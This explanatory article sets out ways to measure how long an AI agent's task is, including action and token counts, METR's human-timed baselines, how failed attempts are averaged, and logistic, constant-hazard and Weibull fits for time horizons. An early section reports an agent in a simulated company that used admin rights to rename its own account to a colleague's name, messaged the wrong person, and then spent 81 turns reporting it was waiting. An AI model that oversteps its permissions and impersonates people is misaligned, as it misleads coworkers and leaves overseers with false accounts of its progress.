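# How to measure how long-horizon an AI agent's task is

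## What can be long about an agent's task

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or something stops it. People who build agents, test them or write rules for them want to know how long a task an agent can handle, but length has several meanings. A task may be long because a skilled person would need hours for it, because it takes many actions, or because those actions have to come one after another. It may keep the agent running all night, or require it to read and write a lot of text, which costs money. Its effects may take weeks to appear. The same task is often long by one of these measures and short by another, so one measure doesn't reliably predict the others.

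### One run with several lengths

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that was much longer by some measures than by others. The run took place in a simulated software company with an office chat, a code repository and a language model that writes the colleagues' replies. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced this company to test how well agents do office work.

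The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. It had administrator rights in the chat, and it used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it kept reporting that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had Turner's name. Xu and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, but in their version the agent renamed another user, so the two descriptions may be of different runs.

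Wang, Wen and colleagues count 98 agent actions in this run. That is a lot for this company, where the best model in Xu and colleagues' own tests averaged about 27 steps per task, with each step being one call to the model. Most of the 98 actions were waiting, though. At one action per turn, everything else the agent did fits into the first 17. The run was also fairly short in time, at 22 minutes. The agent made only two external changes, meaning changes outside its own workspace: the renamed account and the message to the wrong person. Wang, Wen and colleagues hold that these two changes are what matters about the run. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's old name.

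Another length, the time a person would have needed for this task, is unknown because Xu and colleagues did not have the resources to compare their agents with human professionals. It would probably have been a few minutes if Turner was at his desk, but this is a guess.

### Scaffold, run, action, turn, token

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or, by some authors, the harness, gives it tools, carries out the commands it writes, returns the results and keeps this loop going. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of model and scaffold together. In the simulated company, for example, GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks in a scaffold with a single agent and 4.0% in one that divided the work among several agents.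 Xu and colleagues saw the web-browsing agent in the second scaffold lose its place between assignments.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Anthropic calls this a trial, and its full record a transcript. Testers usually run each task several times because a model's output varies from run to run. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation is in the database. In the run with the renamed account, the transcript is long, but the outcome is two small changes that nobody had requested.

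An action is one tool call or command. A turn is one exchange, in which the model writes something and gets something back from its surroundings. The two counts can differ. A model that asks for three files at once takes three actions in one turn. If it only writes that it is still waiting, the turn would contain no action under a strict count, so even the figure of 98 depends on what one chooses to count. The released log of the run holds 201 events because it includes observations as well as actions.

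A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, often a word or a piece of one. Providers charge by the token, with separate prices for what the model reads and what it writes. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Anthropic's sample test for a coding agent logs turns, tool calls, tokens and response times separately, which is sensible because none of these measures can replace another.

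### The task, the run and the agent

Much of the confusion about length comes from mixing up the length of the task, the run and the agent. A task's length is what it requires of whoever attempts it. A run's length is what one attempt used. People also speak of an agent's length, meaning the longest task it can do reliably. For a walk, these would be the distance to the next town, the distance somebody covered on a day when they got lost, and how far that person can usually walk.

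*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, makes the same distinctions. It defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions with the environment that lead from the starting state to completion. This horizon is a property of the task and its environment, regardless of which system attempts the task. The survey uses a separate term, "autonomy time", for the length of task that an agent completes at a fixed success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time a person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has made this measure well known as the "time horizon". "Horizon" can therefore mean either the number of decisions a task requires or the length, in hours of human work, of the tasks an agent can complete.

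Measuring in hours causes confusion because three different quantities use that unit: the time a person needs for a task, the time an agent runs, and the agent's time horizon. An agent with an eight-hour time horizon is likely to succeed, at the stated rate, on tasks that take people eight hours. It might finish such a task in forty minutes, or run for many hours and still fail.

### Required and realized length

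A task's required length is the minimum needed to complete it, and its realized length is what a particular run used. Wang, Wen and colleagues give the example of a task that requires twenty operations but can take eighty if the agent keeps failing and retrying. Sixty of those operations come from the agent's errors, but a reader who sees only the log may conclude that the task required all eighty and credit the agent with the ability to sustain long work.

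Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define a task's required length, *H*\*, as the smallest number of effective actions with which an optimal policy, the best possible way of choosing actions, completes the task. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars on a shopping site has an *H*\* of eight, with actions including searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and checking out. *H*\* doesn't depend on how many attempts an agent needs, so a simple task still counts as short when an agent spends fifty actions failing repeatedly at one part of it.

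Finding *H*\* is harder than defining it. Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest finding it from expert demonstrations, programs that solve the task exactly, or formal descriptions of the task. A demonstration gives only an upper bound. If an expert buys the headphones in eight actions, someone else might need only six. A successful run by an agent also gives an upper bound, usually a looser one.

The number of steps in a failed run sets no upper limit on the number a task needs, and it can be too high or too low as an estimate. In the simulated company, Xu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on the same 175 tasks in the same scaffold. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 40 steps per task and succeeded on 11.4% of them, while GPT-4o averaged about 15 steps and succeeded on 8.6%. Xu and colleagues found Gemini 2.0 Flash stuck in loops or wandering aimlessly, while GPT-4o seemed better at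 giving up early, an impression they call anecdotal. Both models are old now, but that doesn't affect the comparison. Because the tasks were identical, the gap between the averages can't come from the tasks' length, and neither average is an estimate of it.

The run with the renamed account belongs in this group. The agent took 98 actions and never got past the first item on the list, so that count places no limit on what the task required.

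Realized length also includes more than the number of actions. Wang, Wen and colleagues list loop iterations, tool calls, tokens, clock time, external changes, the number of agents taking part and the number of sessions (a session is one continuous interaction with a user). Any of these can grow while the others stay the same.

### How loosely people use "long-horizon"

Chen and colleagues complain that the field conflates three properties. A long-horizon task requires many decisions. A long-context model can attend to many tokens at once. A system with long-term memory can still access what it learned in earlier steps or sessions. Each can occur without the others. An agent with a small context window can work through a task of many decisions if its scaffold keeps summarizing and discarding detail. A model with an enormous context window may retain nothing between sessions. A chatbot that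 stores its user's preferences has long-term memory even if it only handles short requests.

They do not count how many of their 1,547 papers use the term in each sense, so the complaint rests on their reading. It is easy to believe, since their own abstract first describes tasks that last "hours rather than seconds", while their definitions use decisions.

Other recent papers also differ in what they treat as long-horizon. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) requires later activities to build on earlier outputs and on changes to a shared state. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also requires many interdependent steps, and notes that they sometimes run across several context windows or sessions. Xu and colleagues wanted tasks that had more steps and would also take professionals longer, though they didn't time any professionals. *Work Agents* (2026) describes long-horizon agents as those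 that sustain execution over many steps, but neither of the two ways it names to quantify this ability counts steps. METR's analysis uses human time, and RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, compares performance under different time budgets.

These definitions sort tasks differently. Suppose an agent gets ten unrelated errands as a single job. The job requires roughly as many actions as the ten errands combined, so it is long by Wang, Bai and colleagues' *H*\*. They lengthen some of their test tasks this way, joining independent tasks and allowing a little extra for switching and checking. If length means that later work depends on earlier work, as it does for Liu and colleagues, the job is hardly longer than its longest errand.

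A fixed threshold would not work for every kind of agent either. Wang, Bai and colleagues observe that an agent controlling a robot may manage a single movement reliably but fail completely when a task needs three in a row, while web agents can cope with similar numbers of steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues drop the step count and call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. That definition is a reasonable account of what makes such tasks hard, but it doesn't provide a number. They also point out that existing tests challenge agents in different ways. Runs in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens, although the individual decisions are simple. RE-Bench sets time limits of up to eight hours, and its scores can't be converted into Vending-Bench scores.

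### Six measures

A figure for length therefore needs a unit and an owner. The table gives both for the six measures in common use.

| Measure | What it counts | Unit | What it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Time a skilled person needs to complete the task | Minutes or hours | The task |
| Actions | Tool calls and commands | A count | The run; the task, if it is the least number that suffices |
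| Depth | Turns that must come one after another, because each needs the last one's result | A count | The task |
| Runtime | Clock time from the start of the run to its end | Minutes, hours or days | The run |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | A count, often in the millions | The run |
| Consequence delay | Time from an action to the appearance of its effect | Anything from seconds to years | The action and the surroundings it changes |

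Some of these lengths also depend on the agent's tools. An agent that can copy a repository with one command needs fewer actions than one that has to click through a web page to reach the same goal. For this reason, Chen and colleagues treat a task's horizon as dependent on its environment.

None of the measures in the table is a property of the agent. To measure how long a task an agent can handle, a tester has to choose one of these measures, run the agent on many tasks whose length on that measure is already known, and set the success rate the agent must reach. METR's time horizon does this using the time a task takes a human.

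## Timing skilled people on the task

Human time became the usual measure of a task's length because it puts very different tasks on one scale. A person needs a few seconds to pick out the file most likely to hold a password, and about eight hours to speed up a trading program by writing code for a graphics chip. METR researcher David Rein explained why this helps in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a September 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP. Most tests of AI contain tasks of similar difficulty, so models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them within a few years. Researchers then have to rely on their own impressions of how much harder the next test is. If they know how long people take on each task, they can put a test from 2019 and one from 2025 on the same scale.

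### From t-AGI to a measurement

The idea is older than METR's work on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) credits Richard Ngo, who proposed "*t*-AGI" in 2023, where AGI is artificial general intelligence and *t* is a length of time. An AI is a *t*-AGI if, on most tasks, it does better than most human experts who are given time *t* per task. A one-month AGI would have to beat most knowledgeable people who had a month of working hours, about 167, for each task. Ngo argued that such a system would surpass people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries.

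Testing this directly would mean comparing an AI with most experts on most tasks, which is impractical. In a March 2025 paper for METR, Kwa and colleagues used an easier test. They set a standard for each task, measured how long skilled people took to meet it, and checked whether an AI agent could meet it too. The agent only has to succeed half the time, and nearly all the tasks come from software and research work. A one-month time horizon in METR's sense is therefore a much weaker claim than one-month AGI, and Kwa and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

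In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR describes an agent's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" excludes work that many people could share. METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which METR counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Ten unrelated errands would likewise count as ten short tasks. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what they have already tried.

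Two tasks can take people the same time but differ in difficulty. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may take about as long to do so as people who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand take to multiply them, even though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. He said models could already answer olympiad questions that almost no person can, yet often failed at everyday errands. He hoped that timing only competent people would get closer to whatever the models lacked. His intuition was that human time roughly follows the number of actions a task requires, though he called this idea "mushy".

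### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks from three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Where the times come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST (software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside contractors; researchers' estimates for 21 tasks |
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 7 | 8 hours each | A fixed limit that METR gave the contractors |
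| SWAA (single steps of software work) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR employees |

One of the HCAST tasks is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a skilled person nine minutes. Another is to write a script that converts one data format to another, after working out the conversion from examples, which takes 56 minutes. METR has since enlarged the collection.

Every task is self-contained, and a program scores the result. This makes timing practical because a contractor can start without knowing anything about the project, but it also removes much of what makes ordinary work slow. Kwa and colleagues note that the tasks lack other agents to deal with, surroundings that change on their own, tight limits on resources and, with few exceptions, heavy penalties for a single mistake. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that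 METR timed a small, biased sample of people.

People completed every task at least once, but many of these attempts don't count as baselines because METR's own staff made them or the conditions were different.

### The people

A baseline is one person's timed attempt at a task, and METR calls that person a baseliner. Its contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Rein argues against timing random passers-by because they don't do these jobs, so their times would have little to do with the real world. The times also depend on which professionals are chosen, and METR acknowledges in its January note that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than its contractors.

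How well a person knows the project can matter more than their general skill. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and recorded how long the repository's maintainers needed to resolve them. They gave the same issues to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long. The maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as they would a colleague's work.

In one issue, a plotting script stopped because it couldn't find a file. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. Another issue was a one-sentence complaint that a statistical routine did not reweight its data. The maintainer took 20 minutes, while the contractor took 113 and scored 0.25 out of 1, meaning the solution still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. The 113 minutes therefore understates how long a newcomer would need to finish the job.

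Kwa and colleagues also ran three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, on these issues. The agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but their results were consistent with the contractors' times. Five issues is a very small sample, and all three models are old, but the result makes sense because an agent, like a contractor, has not worked on the code before. METR now recommends reading "a two-hour task" as something a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It thinks its times are probably too long for a professional who does equivalent work every day.

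This mistake is easy to make when estimating the length of a task at one's own workplace. A maintainer who knows the code will estimate 20 minutes for the reweighting problem and expect an agent with a one-hour time horizon to complete it easily. On METR's scale, the problem takes nearly two hours or longer, so the agent would probably fail.

### The clock

The contractors who attempt HCAST tasks work in the same environment as the agents. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the agents, because otherwise the two would be attempting different tasks. It records the contractors' screens and audio to catch cheating, and discards attempts in which they used forbidden AI tools. It also pays them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors.

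On RE-Bench, contractors have eight hours to get the best score they can, whereas on HCAST, METR measures how long people take to reach a fixed standard. METR counts each RE-Bench task as eight hours long and sets the passing mark at the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. RE-Bench contractors could use AI tools, which may have raised the passing mark.

For SWAA, METR's normal setup would add between a few seconds and tens of seconds to the measured time, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. Employees instead used a web page with a timer that started once they had read the general instructions and stopped when they answered.

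Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. People made 558 attempts at the longer tasks, of which 286 counted as successful, and 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, of which 236 were successful. On average, HCAST tasks with any successful attempts have fewer than four each, so one unusually slow or fast person can change a task's measured length considerably.

Measured times also include work other than solving the problem. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the times for short tasks proportionally more than those for long ones.

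In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for the AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The 2-to-30-minute tasks might differ partly in how much there is to read, which would help explain the result, but this is a guess.

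### Which average to use

The attempts at a task have to become one number. Suppose four people try a task. Three succeed, after 24, 60 and 150 minutes, and the fourth gives up after 180. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying them and, because there are three, taking the cube root:

(24 × 60 × 150)^(1/3) = 216,000^(1/3) = 60 minutes

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is longer:

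(24 + 60 + 150) / 3 = 78 minutes

Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal, which means that people differ by ratios rather than by a fixed number of minutes. In the example, the fastest person took 24 minutes (60 divided by 2.5) and the slowest took 150 (60 times 2.5), so the two cancel out in the geometric mean. The slowest person pulls the arithmetic mean up, because 150 is 90 minutes above the middle time and 24 is only 36 below it. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean better predicts how well models do.

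METR estimates that using arithmetic means would raise its averages by about 25%. This difference is modest, but it can mislead someone comparing figures from sources that use different means. The better mean also depends on the purpose. A manager paying for a hundred such jobs should use the arithmetic mean, because the total bill depends on all the hours worked, including those of the slowest people.

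### People who fail

METR's calculation excludes the fourth person and gives a task length of 60 minutes. But that person worked for 180 minutes without finishing, which is some evidence that the task is longer than an hour.

One crude remedy is to treat the time when the person gave up as their finishing time. Survival analysis is better. Medical researchers use it for patients who leave a study early, when they know only that some event had not happened by then. Here it would treat the fourth time as "more than 180 minutes" and fit a distribution to the times of all four people. The table gives the results for the invented example, using a log-normal distribution for the survival analysis.

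| Treatment of the failed attempt | Average used | Length of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it, as METR does | Geometric mean | 60 minutes |
| Drop it | Arithmetic mean | 78 minutes |
| Pretend it succeeded at 180 minutes | Geometric mean | 79 minutes |
| Count it as "more than 180 minutes" | Median of the fitted spread | About 92 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues dropped failures for two reasons. They would have needed many more baselines to learn how people's chances of success grow with time on each task. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. METR's payment scheme contributed to some of these failures, because a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task.

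These are good reasons not to treat every failure as proof that a task is long, but they don't justify ignoring failures altogether. If some people failed because the task required a lucky guess, for instance, an agent would face the same problem, so those failures should count. Ignoring them makes tasks look shorter than they are, a bias Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, and an agent that completes those tasks gets too little credit. The bias is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeed.

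Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for models. It came out at about an hour and a half, even though METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because of the payment scheme, and they warn against comparing it with a model's horizon. They are probably right, but that means the payment scheme had a large effect on who finished.

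### Tasks that nobody timed

Kwa and colleagues had to estimate the human time for 21 of the HCAST tasks. They based their estimates on how long similar tasks took and on quality-assurance runs, in which somebody works through a task to check that it functions but doesn't follow the rules for baselines. Rein mentioned a probable example in the interview, a task to find two inputs for which a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing short fingerprints of data, produces the same fingerprint. He thought that METR had only estimated its length. Somebody who knows the right published attack can finish hours sooner than somebody who doesn't, so the time seems hard to estimate accurately.

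Twenty-one of the 170 tasks have no baseline. The gaps are concentrated among the longer tasks, most of which have none, according to METR's January note. These tasks now matter most because the best agents can complete nearly all the short ones. Filling the gaps is slow, since a single baseline for a 30-hour task takes most of a working week and the person may fail.

Estimates may be becoming more common. In November 2026, METR published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*.

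Estimates can also distort a trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real issues from open-source software. Its human times are estimates of how long an engineer would take after spending a few hours getting to know the code. On this test, time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates are part of the reason. They were shorter than contractors' actual times, most of all for the easiest issues, which would make weaker models' horizons look too short and later progress look too fast.

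### How far the errors carry

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a logistic curve to an agent's successes and failures against the time each task takes a human, so errors in those times carry over into the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which a pseudonymous writer posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, tests how much these errors matter. The writer objects that METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, even when it rests on a few attempts or a guess, and adds this uncertainty to the calculation. The writer says AI wrote practically all of the code, so the exact percentages deserve an independent check.

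The time it takes for horizons to double moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves moved more:

| Change to the human times | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each task's time | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Take failed attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Make a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

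Uncertainty in individual times has a small effect, as expected, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out over a large collection of tasks. METR had also found that adding random noise to the baselines made little difference to its results.

Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if METR had consistently hired people slower or faster than the skilled professional it has in mind, an agent with a reported horizon of two hours might really have one of 52 minutes, or of more than four and a half hours. Counting failures would raise the same horizon to between 2 hours 34 minutes and 2 hours 56 minutes. A 20% difference between two agents' horizons from different sources means little unless both sources timed people in the same way.

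The doubling time is more robust because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also scales every horizon by that factor. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every agent's horizon doubles, but the number of months between doublings stays the same.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. The most worrying possibility is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners. They would finish sooner than ordinary baseliners, so the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

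Suppose agents' measured horizon has grown from one minute to eight hours, which is about 8.9 doublings. If the one-minute figure is correct but the eight-hour tasks would really take ordinary baseliners sixteen hours, there were about 9.9 doublings in the same period, so the true doubling time is about 10% shorter than the reported one. The same error has a larger effect over a smaller range. Growth from one hour to eight is three doublings, but growth from one hour to sixteen is four, which shortens the doubling time by a quarter.

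METR argues that errors in its guessed times, even errors that grow with task length, would have little effect on the doubling time over the whole period since 2019, because its longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest. But Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that if the guesses for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

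## Turning success rates into a time horizon

Once every task has a human time, METR runs an agent on each one, usually six to eight times, and records how often it succeeds. Agents complete most tasks that take people a few seconds, and their success rate falls as human time grows. METR fits a curve to these results, and the agent's 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

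Somebody has to choose the curve, though, and several reasonable curves give different horizons for the same runs.

### METR's logistic curve

Kwa and colleagues borrowed their curve from the statistics of exams, where it relates a student's ability to the difficulty of a question. Exam statisticians work out the difficulty from how many students answer correctly. Kwa and colleagues use human time instead:

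p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so p is σ(0), which is one half. The larger β is, the fewer doublings of task length it takes for the agent to go from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing.

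For example, in May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. This section treats the 16-hour lower bound as exact only for the arithmetic.

The ratio between 960 minutes and 186 minutes is 5.16, which is 2.37 doublings. For σ(x) to equal 0.8, x has to be 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. So:

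β = 1.386 / 2.37 = 0.59 (rounded)

With this slope, each doubling of the task's length divides the agent's odds of success by about 1.8. The odds are even at 16 hours. At 32 hours they are 1 to 1.8, or 36%, and at 64 hours they are about 1 to 3.2, or 24%.

Published slopes are directly comparable only if they use the same logarithm base. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), which holds only for natural logarithms. On that scale, the slope for Mythos Preview is 0.84 instead of 0.59, but the horizons are the same.

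To find h and β for a real agent, METR scores every run as a pass or a fail and searches for the pair of values that makes the observed results most probable. Its roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families, and tasks in the same family can be very similar. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

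It then repeats the calculation many times on randomly redrawn families, tasks and runs, to see how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the collection. The resulting confidence interval often runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a much wider interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours around a central estimate of about 12 hours. The upper end is so high because an agent that solves many of the longest tasks leaves few failures from which to estimate its limit.

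### A constant chance of failing

Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed a simpler curve in 2025. Think of a long task as many short stretches of work, where a serious mistake in any of them ruins the result. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far. If this rate stays the same throughout the task, the success rate halves at regular intervals, as a radioactive substance does:

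S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the chance of getting through a task of human time t, and h is again the 50% horizon. An agent has a one-in-two chance on a task as long as its horizon, one in four on a task twice as long, and one in sixteen on a task four times as long. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 × h

This curve is appealing because it has only one unknown, so anyone who knows an agent's 50% horizon can calculate its success rate at every other task length. It also comes with an explanation of why longer tasks are harder.

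However, constant hazard doesn't fit METR's figures very well. For Mythos Preview, it predicts an 80% horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes, while METR's was 3 hours 6 minutes. It makes every 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that the older models they tested had 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter.

Both of those 80% figures come from fitted logistic curves, so they are not a fully independent check. A rougher test uses success rates alone. Under constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The square of 46% is 21%, but the agents completed 35% of the tasks that would take four to eight hours. In March, they completed 23% of the shorter tasks, which implies about 5% of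 the longer ones, but they completed 13%.

This comparison isn't decisive, because the two groups of tasks may differ in more than length and the human times are estimates. But the error is in the same direction as in METR's data, with success declining more slowly on long tasks than it would under a constant hazard.

### When the hazard falls

A Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts, allows the hazard to change as a task gets longer. One way to write it is:

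S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is Ord's curve when k is 1, and when k is below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on. Mythos Preview's two horizons give a k of about 0.69. At that value, the hazard sixteen hours into a task is a bit over 40% of the hazard one hour in.

The table compares the three curves for Mythos Preview, again treating 16 hours as exact. The logistic and Weibull curves match its 80% horizon because each has a second adjustable parameter.

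| Human time of the task | Logistic | Constant hazard | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 91% | 96% | 90% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% | 87% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 24% | 6% | 16% |

Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, and METR tried them too in its March note. To compare the curves, METR removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted agents' results on the removed family. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual logistic curve. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent did slightly better than either, which suggests the data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each agent.

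It is still unclear whether a logistic or a Weibull curve is better, but the choice hardly matters for tasks of up to 16 hours. For a 64-hour task, it changes the predicted success rate from about one in four to one in six. None of METR's tasks at the time took people longer than 30 hours, so there were no results that could show which prediction was more accurate.

### Tasks the agent always or never solves

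A mixture of different tasks produces a falling hazard even if the agent is no more reliable later in a task, so the curve alone isn't enough to show that the agent improves as it works. It could still be improving, perhaps because it has come to understand the problem.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard and half are easy, and its hazard is constant within each kind. Its 50% horizon is 1 hour on the hard tasks and 16 hours on the easy ones. For four-hour tasks, its success rates are 6% and 84%, which average to 45%. For eight-hour tasks, they are 0.4% and 71%, which average to 36%. With a single constant hazard across all tasks, the average would have fallen from 45% to 20%. It falls less than that, even though the hazard on each kind stays the same, because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by four hours, so nearly all the tasks it still completes are easy ones.

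METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, show that tasks of similar length can differ widely in difficulty for an agent. METR puts GPT-5's horizon at roughly 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, which take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve fitted to such results is shallow because human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an agent. Some one-hour tasks are beyond the agent, and some eight-hour tasks are easy for it. As tasks get longer, the average success rate falls gradually because the agent can solve a smaller share of them, even though it almost always succeeds or almost always fails on most individual tasks. If human time captured all of the difficulty, the success rate would drop from nearly 100% to nearly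 zero over a short range of lengths.

Nguyen and Fithian found that, across the 26 AI systems they studied, 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task ended in all successes or all failures. If the runs were independent and each had the chance of success that a METR-style curve gives, about 60% of the sets would have ended that way.

This matters to anyone who plans to run an agent several times and keep the best result. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, two attempts would produce at least one success 75% of the time, and ten would almost guarantee one. For GPT-5, if we assume that the middle third of tasks has an even chance each time, two attempts produce a success on 58% of tasks, and more attempts can't raise that above 67%. A second attempt is also an easy way to learn which kind of task one has, since an agent that has failed twice will probably fail again.

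### Why METR gives no 99% horizon

An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would usually care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one. The 99% horizon is easy to calculate from a fitted curve, but the result depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. For Mythos Preview, constant hazard gives 14 minutes, the logistic curve gives about 4, and the Weibull curve gives about 2.

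Directly measuring a 99% success rate at a given task length would take far more tasks than METR has. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time at that length, a tester would need to see it succeed about 300 times in a row, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of succeeding 299 times in a row. Those successes would have to come from about 300 different tasks of nearly the same length, since the outcome of one run of a task largely predicts the outcome of the next. METR had fewer tasks than that for its entire range, from one second to 30 hours.

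Such tasks would also have to be very short, which METR notes makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. A few faulty tasks would ruin the measurement, because even a perfect agent can't score above 99% if the scoring program wrongly rejects every answer to one task in a hundred. People also fail at trivial work between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 times, according to research cited in METR's March note.

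Kwa and colleagues thought their data couldn't support even a 95% horizon. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at about the same rate. In the original analysis, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. METR's expectation is a reasonable guess about the trend, but it gives no starting point, so an employer can't use it to work out whether today's 99% horizon is two minutes or fourteen.

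### Small changes with large effects

When the curve is shallow, changing the success rate on long tasks by a few percentage points also makes the 50% horizon much longer or shorter.

Results on very short tasks also affect the horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks far below the horizon, but agents occasionally fail these. Such failures flatten the fitted curve, which changes where it crosses 50% and 80%. In its March note, METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the agent succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

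An agent could appear to have got worse only because it stopped making silly mistakes on easy tasks, which is a strange property for a measure of ability.

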